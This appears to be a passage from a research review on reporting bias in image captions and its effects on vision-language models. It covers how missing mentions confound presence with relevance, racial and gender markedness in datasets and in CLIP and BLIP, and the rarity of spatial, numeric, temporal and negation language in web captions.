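An ordinary model with the same number of parameters scored 33.8 on the caption words and 4.5 on the tags, so the extra parameters don't explain the gains. Giving the relevance head the picture as input also mattered. When Misra and colleagues instead gave each word fixed mention rates for all photographs, the score on caption words rose only to 34.3. People's reasons for leaving something out evidently depend on the scene. In the paper's examples, the model predicts that people will mention a fence between a bear and a person but not one at a football match.

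The second row matters most because it is the only one that measures presence. A model trained on the true object labels scored 76.3, so the two-part model closed about a quarter of the gap between captions and full labels. But the mention output, which is supposed to copy the caption writers, improved nearly as much. The two outputs differ by only 0.3 points, and that difference might well disappear in another training run. Misra and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because captions for these 73 kinds omit fewer of the large objects. Another possibility is that the extra structure helped the network learn better features in general, without making the presence head represent presence much better than the mention output does.

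Colours are harder to judge. COCO has no complete list of what is yellow in each photograph, so the paper has no numerical test of whether colours are predicted correctly in cases like the bananas in its opening illustration. Its evidence for colours consists of selected pictures.

The Flickr experiment has a similar limit because its test labels were also people's own tags, so a model that correctly found an untagged tree would lose points for it. The experiment used about 89,000 photographs, each with between 5 and 30 usable tags, and the two-part model roughly doubled the ordinary model's score. This is good evidence that the method predicts tagging habits, but it is little evidence of whether the method can detect objects that people leave untagged.

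### One product, many explanations

People seldom mention things that are absent, so for simplicity suppose they never do. Captions then reveal only a product:

P(mention | image) = P(mention | present, image) × P(present | image)

Several combinations of presence and mention rates fitted the bicycle labels overall, and each single picture is ambiguous in the same way. Each multiplication in the table below takes the probability that yellow is present times the probability that people mention it when it is.

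| Explanation | Yellow Vespa | Yellow bananas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The intended one | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| The two factors swapped | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| People mention everything present | 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 | 0.045 × 1 = 0.045 |

Under either of the lower two explanations, the bananas are almost certainly not yellow. Yes-or-no records of mentions can't rule out either one, because all three explanations predict the same rate of mentions for every picture. Statisticians call the factors "not identifiable".

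An object missing from a caption may be absent or just unmentioned, which is the general problem with positive and unlabelled data. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, give the example of a survey about illicit drugs, where the "no" answers mix people who don't take them with people who won't admit it. They also show that if the probability of presence and the probability that a present object is mentioned are both logistic functions, meaning weighted sums of the same fixed features squeezed between 0 and 1, then only one pair of functions fits the data. But the data don't determine which function is presence and which is mention.

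The last row of the table shows a failure that Bekker and Davis warn about. A model that always sets the labelling probability to 1 and uses its presence estimate to predict labels fits the data perfectly but is useless for finding unlabelled cases.

Getting this wrong can be worse than ignoring the problem. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, simulated 4,000 patients, some of whom had a condition that doctors would diagnose only after the study ended. Two of the four features determined who had the condition, and the other two determined how soon the diagnosis came. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing, and 0.90 was the best achievable:

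- Plain logistic regression, which treated undiagnosed patients as healthy, scored 0.81.
- A two-factor model scored 0.57 when both factors could use all four features.
- The same model scored 0.90 when its labelling factor could use only the two features that affected diagnosis.

The unrestricted model's scores varied a lot between runs, and in one variant of the simulation they averaged 0.24, much worse than guessing. Weng and Engelhard found that its labelling factor had often learned to identify who had the condition, leaving the other factor little useful to learn. This is roughly the swap in the second row of the table.

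### What separates the factors in practice

Misra and colleagues' model didn't collapse in this way, so something other than the captions must have kept its two heads distinct. It may have been the way training began. For the first two of four passes through the data, Misra and colleagues fixed the relevance head as if people always mention what is present and never mention what is absent. This makes P(mention | image) equal P(present | image), so the presence head trains as an ordinary caption classifier. A swap is then unlikely, because the presence head has already learned to recognise things by the time the relevance head starts to learn. But the model also starts from the explanation Bekker and Davis warn about. The last two passes can move it away from that explanation, but the training loss doesn't specifically reward moving towards the truth, which may be why the two outputs score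 so similarly.

In the main version of the architecture, the presence head uses a 12 × 12 grid of regions and gives a high probability if any region appears to contain the object, while the relevance head uses an average over the whole picture. This suits the fence example, since a fence occupies part of a picture but its importance depends on the rest of the scene. It suits size less well, because a bicycle's size is visible in the region around it and barely affects the average. The presence head can therefore learn to ignore small bicycles more easily than the relevance head can learn that people don't mention them.

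The third influence is a preference for simple rules. Both heads read the same features, and the weights for each word are the same for every photograph. "Yellow" is probably an easier rule to learn than "yellow, unless it is a banana", so the presence head may apply what it learned from Vespas to bananas. This is an assumption about which rules are easier for a network to learn, and it could fail whenever the omission follows an equally simple visual pattern. For example, "large bicycle" may be no harder to learn than "bicycle". The proof by Furmańczyk and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it treats the features as fixed, while this network adjusts its features during training.

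No arrangement of heads can recover a kind of thing that people never mention. If the mention rate for bicycles at the back of sheds is zero, the product of presence probability and mention rate is zero whether or not a bicycle is there. A presence head could still recognise one by its resemblance to bicycles that people do mention, but the captions would provide no evidence for or against that guess.

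### Information that would settle it

Bekker and Davis replace these implicit assumptions with an explicit one. They assume that whether a positive case gets a label depends only on certain known features, and that other features sometimes make it certain whether a case is positive. In their example of classifying commercial web pages, a page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever information the labeller used to choose which pages to label. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each unlabelled case is to be positive and refitting the two factors. Each round also lowers the estimated labelling rates slightly, to steer away from the explanation in which every positive case gets a label.

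In the simulation by Weng and Engelhard, a restriction of this kind made the difference between 0.57 and 0.90. It is hard to justify for photographs, because an object's size, position and oddity all affect whether people mention it, and a model has to read them from the same pixels that show whether the object is there. Medical records offer another clue, the date of each diagnosis, which Weng and Engelhard found useful when the features that affected labelling were unknown.

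COCO has five captions for each photograph, but Misra and colleagues merged them into a single yes-or-no label. In *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) prove that one unreliable label per example isn't enough to identify the true label without further assumptions. Under their model, a problem with two possible answers needs at least three labels per example.

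Counting how many of a photograph's captions mention an object gives more information than a single caption, because the counts show how often writers agree. Suppose 10% of captions mention a bicycle in each of two collections of photographs. In the first, half the photographs contain a bicycle, and each writer mentions it 20% of the time when it is there. In the second, a fifth contain one, and each writer mentions it half the time. With one caption per photograph, the collections look identical. With five, about 66% of photographs in the first collection have no mention, compared with 81% in the second, where mentions cluster on fewer photographs. Using this difference to separate presence from mention works only if the writers choose independently. If all five ignore a bicycle because it is behind a crowd, their agreement looks like evidence that there isn't one.

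Labels for other objects can help in a similar way. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) derives conditions under which the labels' error rates can be determined from which objects tend to appear together. But it assumes that those rates depend only on the kind of object, and Misra and colleagues got almost no improvement from fixed rates like these.

The most direct remedy is to check some of the data. In *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, Veit, Alldrin and colleagues used about 40,000 photographs with human-verified labels to train a network that corrects the labels on 9 million others. This worked better than continuing to train an ordinary model on the verified photographs. But a machine had generated the original labels, and about a quarter were false, so the result shows more about correcting wrong labels than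 about restoring missing ones.

Developers also need verified cases to choose between methods. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that many published methods were tuned using confirmed negatives, which positive-unlabeled data lacks by definition. In their comparison, no method performed best in every test, and some early, simple ones did well.

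### When each picture has only one label

Image classification has a similar problem, because many datasets give each picture only one label even when several would be correct. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model trained on such data can still learn to name everything in a picture, in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*.

If training skips the missing labels, only positive labels remain, and a model can get a perfect training score by answering yes to everything. The usual alternative is to treat every missing label as a no. Most of these assumed negatives are correct, since any one photograph contains few of the possible objects, but Cole and colleagues found that the few false ones can make a model considerably worse. They tried giving assumed negatives less weight, and also estimating the missing labels during training while keeping the average number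 of objects per picture near a set value. Captions don't provide that average, so it has to come from another source. On one dataset with 20 categories, the second method performed nearly as well as training on complete labels.

Cole and colleagues made their test data from fully labelled pictures by keeping one label per picture at random, whereas people tend to name what is large or central. *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, Perona and Cole, 2023) repeated the experiment on COCO with a more realistic selection, in which the chance of keeping a label depended on the object's size, its closeness to the centre, or how often people spot that kind of object. The scores are mean average precision.

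| Training method | Random | By size | By position | By kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat missing as absent | 62.3 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| The same, with softened labels | 64.8 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.8 |
| Estimate missing labels | 66.3 | 60.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Treat missing as uncertain | 70.7 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.6 |

Size lowered scores the most, by 7.3 points on average, and it is also the factor that stood out in COCO's captions. The best method's lead over treating unlabeled objects as absent fell from 8.4 points to 4.2. The methods stayed in roughly the same order, so omitting labels at random is a reasonable way to compare them, but it overstates how well they would handle human annotators' omissions.

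Later methods mostly try to fill in the missing labels. *Incomplete Multi-Label Image Recognition by Co-learning Semantic-Aware Features and Label Recovery* (2025) does this with the model's own predictions, but it starts from data that mark which labels are missing, and captions don't. *Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) describes other approaches, including training losses that reject doubtful negatives and labels predicted by CLIP. Because CLIP also learned from captions, it may miss some of the same things that people do.

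Re-annotation shows how much single labels leave out. Each picture in a dataset of photographed activities had been labelled with one verb. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) reports that when annotators added every verb that fitted, the 25,200 test pictures ended up with about 119,000 labels, an average of 4.74 each.

The labels in ImageNet, the best-known classification benchmark, also leave out objects that are in the images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the benchmark's 50,000 validation images and found that a third contain objects from more than one of its 1,000 classes. They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The omissions aren't strictly reporting bias, because the single label usually came from the search term that retrieved the image, and no annotator decided that the other objects weren't worth naming.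 But for a model trained on these labels, a missing label could still mean either that the object is absent or that it was left out.

With the new labels, which accept any correct object, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Corrected errors account for part of GPT-5.4's gain. But this difference would be expected if EVA-02 had learned which of several objects ImageNet tends to name, and GPT-5.4 had been marked wrong for naming a different one.

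Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object. This proved unworkable because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then asked for only the objects that stand out on first viewing. Even a careful list of what is present therefore involves a decision about what is worth listing, though here the annotators share a written rule that anyone using the labels can read.

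## Descriptions of people: race and gender are named when the writer finds them unusual

Caption writers also choose what to mention about people. A writer may call one woman "a doctor" and another "a Black doctor", although the race of both is equally visible. The longer description is called marked and the plain one unmarked. The terms come from grammar, where English marks the plural "cats" with an ending and leaves the singular "cat" bare. As *Marked Personas* (2023) recounts, scholars later extended the terms to social groups, noting that American texts usually mention race only for people who aren't white and that masculinity tends to be the default gender.

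Writers leave out "white" for a doctor much as they leave out "yellow" for a banana, but leaving out race also affects what the word "doctor" comes to mean. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of doctors, 900 white and 100 Black, and writers mention race for half of the Black doctors and none of the white ones. The caption "a doctor" then appears with 900 white doctors and 50 Black ones. Black doctors make up 10% of all the photographs but only 5.3% of those with the plain caption, so a model trained on these captions can learn a stronger association between "doctor" and white people than the full set of photographs supports.

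### Babies, portraits and everyday scenes

Flickr30K contains about 30,000 photographs, each with five crowdsourced descriptions. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, Van Miltenburg (2016) searched the descriptions for phrases such as "Asian baby", then sorted by hand all 697 pictures whose descriptions include the word "baby".

| Baby in the picture | Pictures | Pictures where a writer mentioned race | Share |
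| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% |

When a baby was described as white, only one of the five writers mentioned it, compared with an average of three for babies described as Asian. The counts are very small, and the search found no racial marker for most Black and Asian babies. The pictures also differed in other ways that could have affected the descriptions.

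Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, removed most of those differences by using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression against a white background. The people pictured had stated their own race and gender. Crowd workers in the United States and India gave each portrait ten tags of one or two words. The table shows how often at least one tag was about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

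| Person in the portrait | US workers | Indian workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

The effect is strong for Asian faces, weaker for Black ones and absent for Latino ones. Workers also mentioned white people's race, perhaps because they needed ten tags for a person in a grey T-shirt and had little else to describe. The difference is clearer in the order of the tags. US workers began with race for 15% of Asian men and 12% of Asian women, but for only 5% of white men and 2% of white women. Workers in India, few of whom were presumably white, followed a similar pattern, so writers don't simply treat their own group as the default.

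These portraits provide no evidence that people mention women's gender more often than men's. US workers mentioned gender for 75% of both white men and white women. But as van Miltenburg notes, people tend to mention gender when it isn't what they expect for a person's role, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse", and the grey T-shirts in these portraits don't suggest a role. The evidence on annotators is therefore firmer for race than for gender.

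Caption writers usually don't mention race, whether they are describing Black or white people. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched COCO's captions for racial terms. They estimate that writers used one for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white, 18 times the rate. In about a quarter of the cases where writers did call somebody white, the same caption mentioned a person of another race. We would expect this if writers mention what is relevant to the question under discussion, because "the white woman" is useful when there are two women to tell apart.

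### Who is pictured, who is marked, and what writers guess

A model could learn to connect "person" with white faces even if caption writers treated everybody alike, because most of the people in its training pictures may be white. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers judge the skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO. Of the photographs with a reasonably large person in them, 64.6% showed lighter-skinned people and 7.0% darker-skinned people. (The rest were mixed or unclear.)

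In COCO, darker-skinned people appear in 9.78% of the photographs that clearly belong to one group or the other. Removing the captions that mention race, at the rates above, lowers their share to 9.73%. The choice of photographs therefore affects who the plain word describes far more than marking does. Marking would matter more in a dataset where writers name race as often as in the doctor example.

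Writers also add things that a photograph doesn't show, which van Miltenburg calls unwarranted inferences. Annotators described a man and a woman talking at work as a boss scolding an employee, and called dark-skinned people African-American whether or not the picture came from the United States. *Women also Snowboard* (2018) gives the example of assuming that a woman with a child is the child's mother. This differs from reporting bias because the writer invents a fact instead of omitting one, but a model trained on such captions may learn similar stereotypes.

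The portraits are best for separating description from image content, because the pictures differ little apart from the people's faces and hair. They are less useful for separating marking from inference, because a worker who writes "Asian" is also guessing. Some guesses went further, such as the tag "non-american" that US workers gave an Asian man, even though the database's subjects were recruited in America.

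Zhao and colleagues tried to make the same separation with ordinary photographs. They covered up the people, paired pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned people by how similar the rest of the scene looked, and kept the closest pairs, a total of 876 images. A classifier given the covered pictures couldn't tell the two groups apart, scoring 44.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Classifiers given only the human captions scored 68.9 using whole sentences and 61.8 using common words with racial terms excluded. People therefore seem to describe similar scenes differently depending on the skin color of the people in them, and not only by naming race. But the matching ignored the people themselves, so some of the difference may come from their clothes or what they were doing.

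### "A photo of a person"

In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP treats some groups as the default. They used FairFace, a set of 86,744 face photographs, and balanced the groups they compared. For each face, CLIP scored the caption "a photo of a person" against captions that named one of seven races or ethnicities. The plain caption scored higher for 47.9% of white faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and at most about 5% of faces from each of the other groups.

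The result was equally clear when the alternatives named an age range. The plain caption won for more than half of people in their thirties, 6.7% of people over 70, and under 1% of children under 10. When the alternatives named a gender, it won for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. This result is harder to interpret because the alternatives were phrases like "a photo of a female person", and caption writers would normally say "woman".

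*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three sets of faces, and the plain caption scored higher than the one with "white" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of white men in 5% steps. CLIP's score for the "Black" label changed across the steps, while its scores for "white" and "person" stayed nearly equal and nearly constant.

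CLIP could have learned this from writers who leave out "white", but an idealised calculation shows that the choice of pictures could also produce it. In theory, a contrastive model that fits its training data perfectly ranks captions for a picture by how many times more often each caption appears with that kind of picture than with pictures in general. Here are those ratios for the doctors under three assumptions. "Uneven marking" means that writers name race for half of the Black doctors and one in a thousand white ones.

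| Training data | White doctor: "doctor" | White doctor: "white doctor" | Black doctor: "doctor" | Black doctor: "Black doctor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% white, even marking | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 50% white, uneven marking | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 90% white, uneven marking | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.53 | 10.00 |

The caption "white doctor" scores 1.11 whenever 90% of the doctors are white, however rarely people write it, because it appears only with white doctors and 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. In every row, the specific caption should score higher for both groups. Its lead is at least threefold for Black doctors, but for white doctors it is only 11% in the top row and 6% in the bottom one, which a real model's errors could easily reverse. CLIP's roughly even split on white faces looks like this kind of near-tie.

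Since the top row has no difference in marking, the CLIP result can't show how much caption writers contributed. Balancing the test faces doesn't help, because the question is about the training data, which OpenAI hasn't released. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same model twice on the same pictures, once with captions that mention race unevenly and once with captions that mention it evenly.

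### Who counts as American

BLIP, another vision-language model, can write captions and answer questions, so researchers can compare its output more directly with what annotators write. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave it faces from the Chicago Face Database, which Otterbacher and colleagues also used. Depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, its captions mentioned race for 13–37% of Asian people, 2–18% of Black people, and no white people. Human taggers had mentioned race for about a third of the white faces, but they had ten tags to fill, while BLIP wrote a single caption.

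When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of white people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. Nationality can't be determined from a face, and BLIP can answer "I don't know", but here it always answered yes or no. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of Asian people.

Marking may explain part of this. If writers seldom call Asian Americans "American", a model sees few examples that connect the word with their faces. BLIP's captions fit this explanation. When they mentioned a Black person's race, 93% used "African American", but for Asian people they always used "Asian" and never "Asian American". However, a web collection also contains many photographs taken in Asia, which would have the same effect on the model. So would writers guessing that a stranger is foreign, as the tagger above did.

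Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to guide an image generator that started from a portrait and the words "an American person". The generator brightened Black people's skin by 35%, which Wolfe and Caliskan interpret as further evidence of the association. It also brightened White people's skin by 16%, so some of the change may be unrelated to race.

### Larger and newer models

The evidence so far offers little hope that scale will weaken these associations, even though larger language models mostly learned typical colours. Most of that evidence concerns related biases rather than marking itself.

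Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In the only test involving people, models had to judge whether a celebrity had blonde hair. The researchers scored each model on the combination of hair colour and gender it handled worst, typically blonde men. Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but they often differ in other ways too, such as having better training data. When the researchers compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did better in 10 of 26 comparisons and scored 0.56 percentage points lower on average.

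They found that the training data was a better guide, and reported that careful data selection improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points on a test about cars. But selection made almost no difference on the hair test, where the same two datasets averaged 78.0% and 77.7%.

Adding data hasn't reliably helped either. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on unbalanced web data matched randomly chosen pictures with "Male" much more readily than with "Female". Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples reduced neither this preference nor the models' association of occupations with gender. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective but different data. A larger image encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP but increased both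 gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP, so the effect of model size seems to depend on the training data.

Image generators must fill in details that a prompt omits, including what "a person" looks like. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing pictures that Stable Diffusion made for "a person" with those it made for named genders and places. It measured similarity with CLIP, which has its own biases. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) documents gender and skin-tone bias in two newer commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Some generators have a language model expand the user's prompt before generating the image, which can also introduce marking. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) proposes measuring how much more the language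 model elaborates when a prompt names a culture than when it names none.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) finds that small changes to a test, such as masking objects or blurring backgrounds, alter the gender bias that researchers measure. Part of what they attribute to gender may therefore come from the surroundings.

### Name it for everybody, or for nobody?

One remedy is to record race and gender for every person in a dataset. This removes the asymmetry and lets researchers check for bias, since every comparison of groups in this section depended on such records. But annotators often can't tell someone's race or gender from a picture. Zhao and colleagues let workers answer "unsure", which left 26.6% of people without a gender label. Workers disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces, and people who didn't fit stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Forcing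 an answer would therefore produce the most errors for the people who least fit stereotypes. Skin colour is also only a rough substitute for race, and annotators can't determine from either how somebody identifies.

Complete labels don't change who is in the pictures. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) describes a project to relabel people in Google's Open Images collection, and reports that people who present as masculine still predominate after the relabeling.

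The opposite remedy is to leave race and gender out of all captions. Zhao and colleagues suggest instructions along these lines, which make sense when the annotator would only be guessing. But earlier research that they cite found that blind people and people with low vision want descriptions to include race in some contexts, and a model trained without such words would do this poorly. Removing the words also does not make the pictures more balanced, and it may leave other differences in the captions, since the classifier restricted to common words did better than chance without any racial terms.

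Van Miltenburg argues against simply removing the bias, because the captions would then be less representative of how people describe things. A system that interprets human language can use the fact that "baseball player" probably refers to a man, even if a system that writes captions shouldn't assume it. Van Miltenburg would prefer that models learn separately what a picture contains and how it compares with people's expectations, which is close to what Misra and colleagues attempted with their presence and relevance heads.

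Datasets can make a similar separation. Otterbacher and colleagues suggest asking workers for a set number of observations of each type, such as two concrete details and two demographic characteristics. A developer could keep the demographic answers in a separate field, allow "unsure", and use them only when the purpose requires them. Asking the people in the photographs for this information, as the Chicago Face Database did, avoids guessing, but nobody can do that for hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web.

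## Position, number, time and negation in web captions

Much of what captions omit is harder to list in advance than race or gender, which a dataset can record in a separate field. Kamath and colleagues study four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what happens before or after, and what is absent. They argue that caption writers almost everywhere leave these out, that vision-language models are bad at them as a result, and that more of the same data won't help. The evidence for the omissions is strong. The argument about scale fits contrastive models well, but by 2024 generative models, which write an answer instead of scoring captions, could answer simple questions about position.

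### Why people seldom write "left of"

Kamath and colleagues start their argument from Grice's maxims. If people say only what the exchange requires, they are more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Kamath and colleagues also give more specific reasons why captions omit each of position, number, time and negation.

"A cat left of a dog" may be accurate, but it makes the reader wonder why the side matters and whose left the writer means. "A cat and a dog" avoids both problems. When people mention position, they usually describe the smaller or more movable thing relative to the other. They write "a poster above a bed", and hardly ever "a bed under a poster".

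A caption writer has to count the cats to write "six cats". Few readers care whether there were six or seven, so "a group of cats" is enough.

Some facts about time are too obvious to state. Nobody who captions a picture of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will fall. In other cases the writer doesn't know what happened next, and Grice has a separate maxim against saying things without adequate evidence.

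As for negation, people have no reason to caption a photograph of a cat and a dog "there are no parrots" unless someone expected parrots. Negative sentences also take people longer to process than positive ones.

The definition of reporting bias fits position better than it fits time or negation. In nearly every photograph with two objects, one has a position relative to the other, so the gap between how often this is true and how often people mention it is clearly large. When a caption leaves out a fact about time, the writer often can't see that fact. Negation has no sensible true frequency to compare with how often people mention it, because every photograph lacks an endless number of things.

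### Keywords in two billion captions

LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion web images that was used to train many OpenCLIP models. Each image is paired with its alt-text, the short text attached to an image on a web page. Kamath and colleagues searched these texts for a few keywords per type, then checked 100 matches for each type by hand to see whether the words described something visible in the picture. "Jeans under $25", for example, contains "under" but doesn't describe position. They estimated the true rate by multiplying the share of texts with a keyword by the share of checked matches that were genuine.

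They did the same for COCO's captions and for the training data of two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. The table gives estimated true rates as percentages of all texts, with the raw keyword matches in brackets.

| | Keywords | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 data | Molmo data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | on top of, under, left of, right of | 0.1 (0.3) | 3.7 (3.7) | 4.7 (5.8) | 2.2 (3.3) |
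| Number | two to ten, 2 to 10 | 1.7 (8.8) | 10.4 (10.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 16.8 (28.8) |
| Time | before, after | 0.2 (0.9) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (1.7) | 0.3 (2.9) |
| Negation | not, n't | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 1.4 (5.2) | 3.2 (6.0) |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, about 30 times the rate for all the position phrases together. The position phrases still appear in about 0.1% of the two billion captions, or two million, so a shortage of examples is only part of the argument. The rest depends on how much a model can learn from each example.

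Position is far rarer in LAION than in COCO, probably because a lot of alt-text isn't written to describe the picture. On a shop's website, it is mostly there to identify the product. COCO's writers were describing scenes, so they mentioned position and number fairly often. They were instructed not to describe past or future events, which helps explain why they rarely mentioned time. Instructions can also make these details much more common, as Kamath and colleagues found when they asked annotators to include them.

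The estimates are rough. About one in eight of LAION's negation matches was genuine, but a share based on 100 captions could easily be off by six percentage points, so the true rate might be from 0.05% to 0.15%, which is still very low.

The short keyword lists are a bigger limitation. The position list lacks "above", "behind" and "next to", and the negation list lacks "no" and "without". Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it almost never described position in a sample from LAION, appearing instead in phrases like "on sale". In COCO, "on" must describe position much more often, so 3.7% is probably an underestimate. The missing negation words may not matter much. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a separate count in which only 0.7% of captions in LAION-400M, a smaller collection, contained any negation word. That is close to the 0.8% of raw matches here.

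Mention rates also don't show how often writers had something to mention. Misra and colleagues could compare COCO's captions with a list of the objects in each picture, but nobody has such a list for LAION. This matters most for number. In the captions Kamath and colleagues looked at that gave a number, the number was usually "two", partly because few of the pictures contained more than two of anything, so some of the scarcity of larger numbers comes from the choice of pictures.

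### Four multiple-choice tests

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing datasets to test whether models had learned these skills anyway. For each picture, the model has to choose the right caption.

- **Position:** 412 pictures of two household objects, one on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other, with four captions to choose from.
- **Number:** 507 pictures with captions such as "3 light bulbs", where the number can be anything from 2 to 10.
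- **Time:** 200 pictures, each with one caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.
- **Negation:** 800 close-ups of a single object, with four captions of the form "a photo of an apple that is not red". Three of the captions deny something true of the object, so only one is correct.

A contrastive model chooses the caption it matches most strongly with the picture. A generative model receives all the options at once, except in the number test, where it gives a number instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

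| | Position | Number | Time | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 11.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 (large) | 28.4 | 59.0 | 52.0 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 74.5 | 28.4 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
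| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 97.0 | 64.7 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP's negation scores are well below chance, as would happen if it ignored the word "not". Suppose a picture shows a red, round, shiny apple, and four captions say that it is not red, not round, not shiny and not green. Only the last is true. A model that ignores "not" picks the caption whose attribute best fits the picture, so it chooses one of the first three unless it wrongly rates "green" as the best fit. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's score on this test was about 100 minus its score for recognising the same attributes, as expected if it ignores negation completely.

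The number test is probably too easy for OpenCLIP, because the test pictures come from LAION, its training data. Kamath and colleagues shortened the captions so that they no longer matched the training text, but the model may still have seen a picture together with the right number. The test also uses only pictures whose original caption writers thought the number worth mentioning, so it can't show how well a model counts in the much more common case where writers would leave the number out.

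### Does a higher mention rate mean a higher score?

Kamath and colleagues point out that models do better on a skill when it comes up more often in their training data. Relative to chance, OpenCLIP did best on number, which is also the most frequent of the four skills in LAION. Molmo's data have more numbers and negations than LLaVA's, and Molmo scored higher on tests of both.

For position and time, though, the pattern is reversed. LLaVA's data mention each about twice as often as Molmo's (4.7% against 2.2% for position), but Molmo scored higher on both. One reason may be that Molmo's data also include the coordinates of objects. Kamath and colleagues note that these are meant to help with position and counting, and that a keyword search doesn't pick them up. The two models also differ in many other ways. Both were built on language models that had already learned from ordinary text how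 people use words like "left" and "before", so they didn't learn these words only from captions.

Difficulty may also explain some of the pattern. Models are better at small numbers than at large ones, and captions mention small numbers more often. But two cats are also easier to count than nine, whatever the training data contain. Models do worse with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under". Captions mention left and right less often, but these words are also more ambiguous because they depend on a point of view.

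### Thirty-two sizes of the same model

The scaling study is a cleaner comparison, because all its models belong to one family. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which varied in the size of the model, the size of the training set (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs) and the number of examples seen during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). On ImageNet, errors fall steeply as computing power increases. The results on the four tests were much worse:

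- On position and time, more computing power didn't reduce errors.
- On number it did, but reaching human performance at that rate would take several orders of magnitude more.
- On negation the error rate fell very slightly and stayed at around 87%.

Increasing only the model size or only the amount of data gave the same result. *Visual Reasoning Requires Rethinking Vision-Language Beyond Scaling*, an earlier evaluation of nearly 60 vision-language models on more than 50 benchmarks, makes a similar point in its title.

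These results are good evidence that contrastive training on web captions, the standard method at the time, would not produce these skills at any affordable size. They are weaker evidence about what scale can do in general, because the predictions for larger models come from extending a fitted curve. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such curves could stop holding at much larger scales, and the curve for position didn't fit the existing data well.

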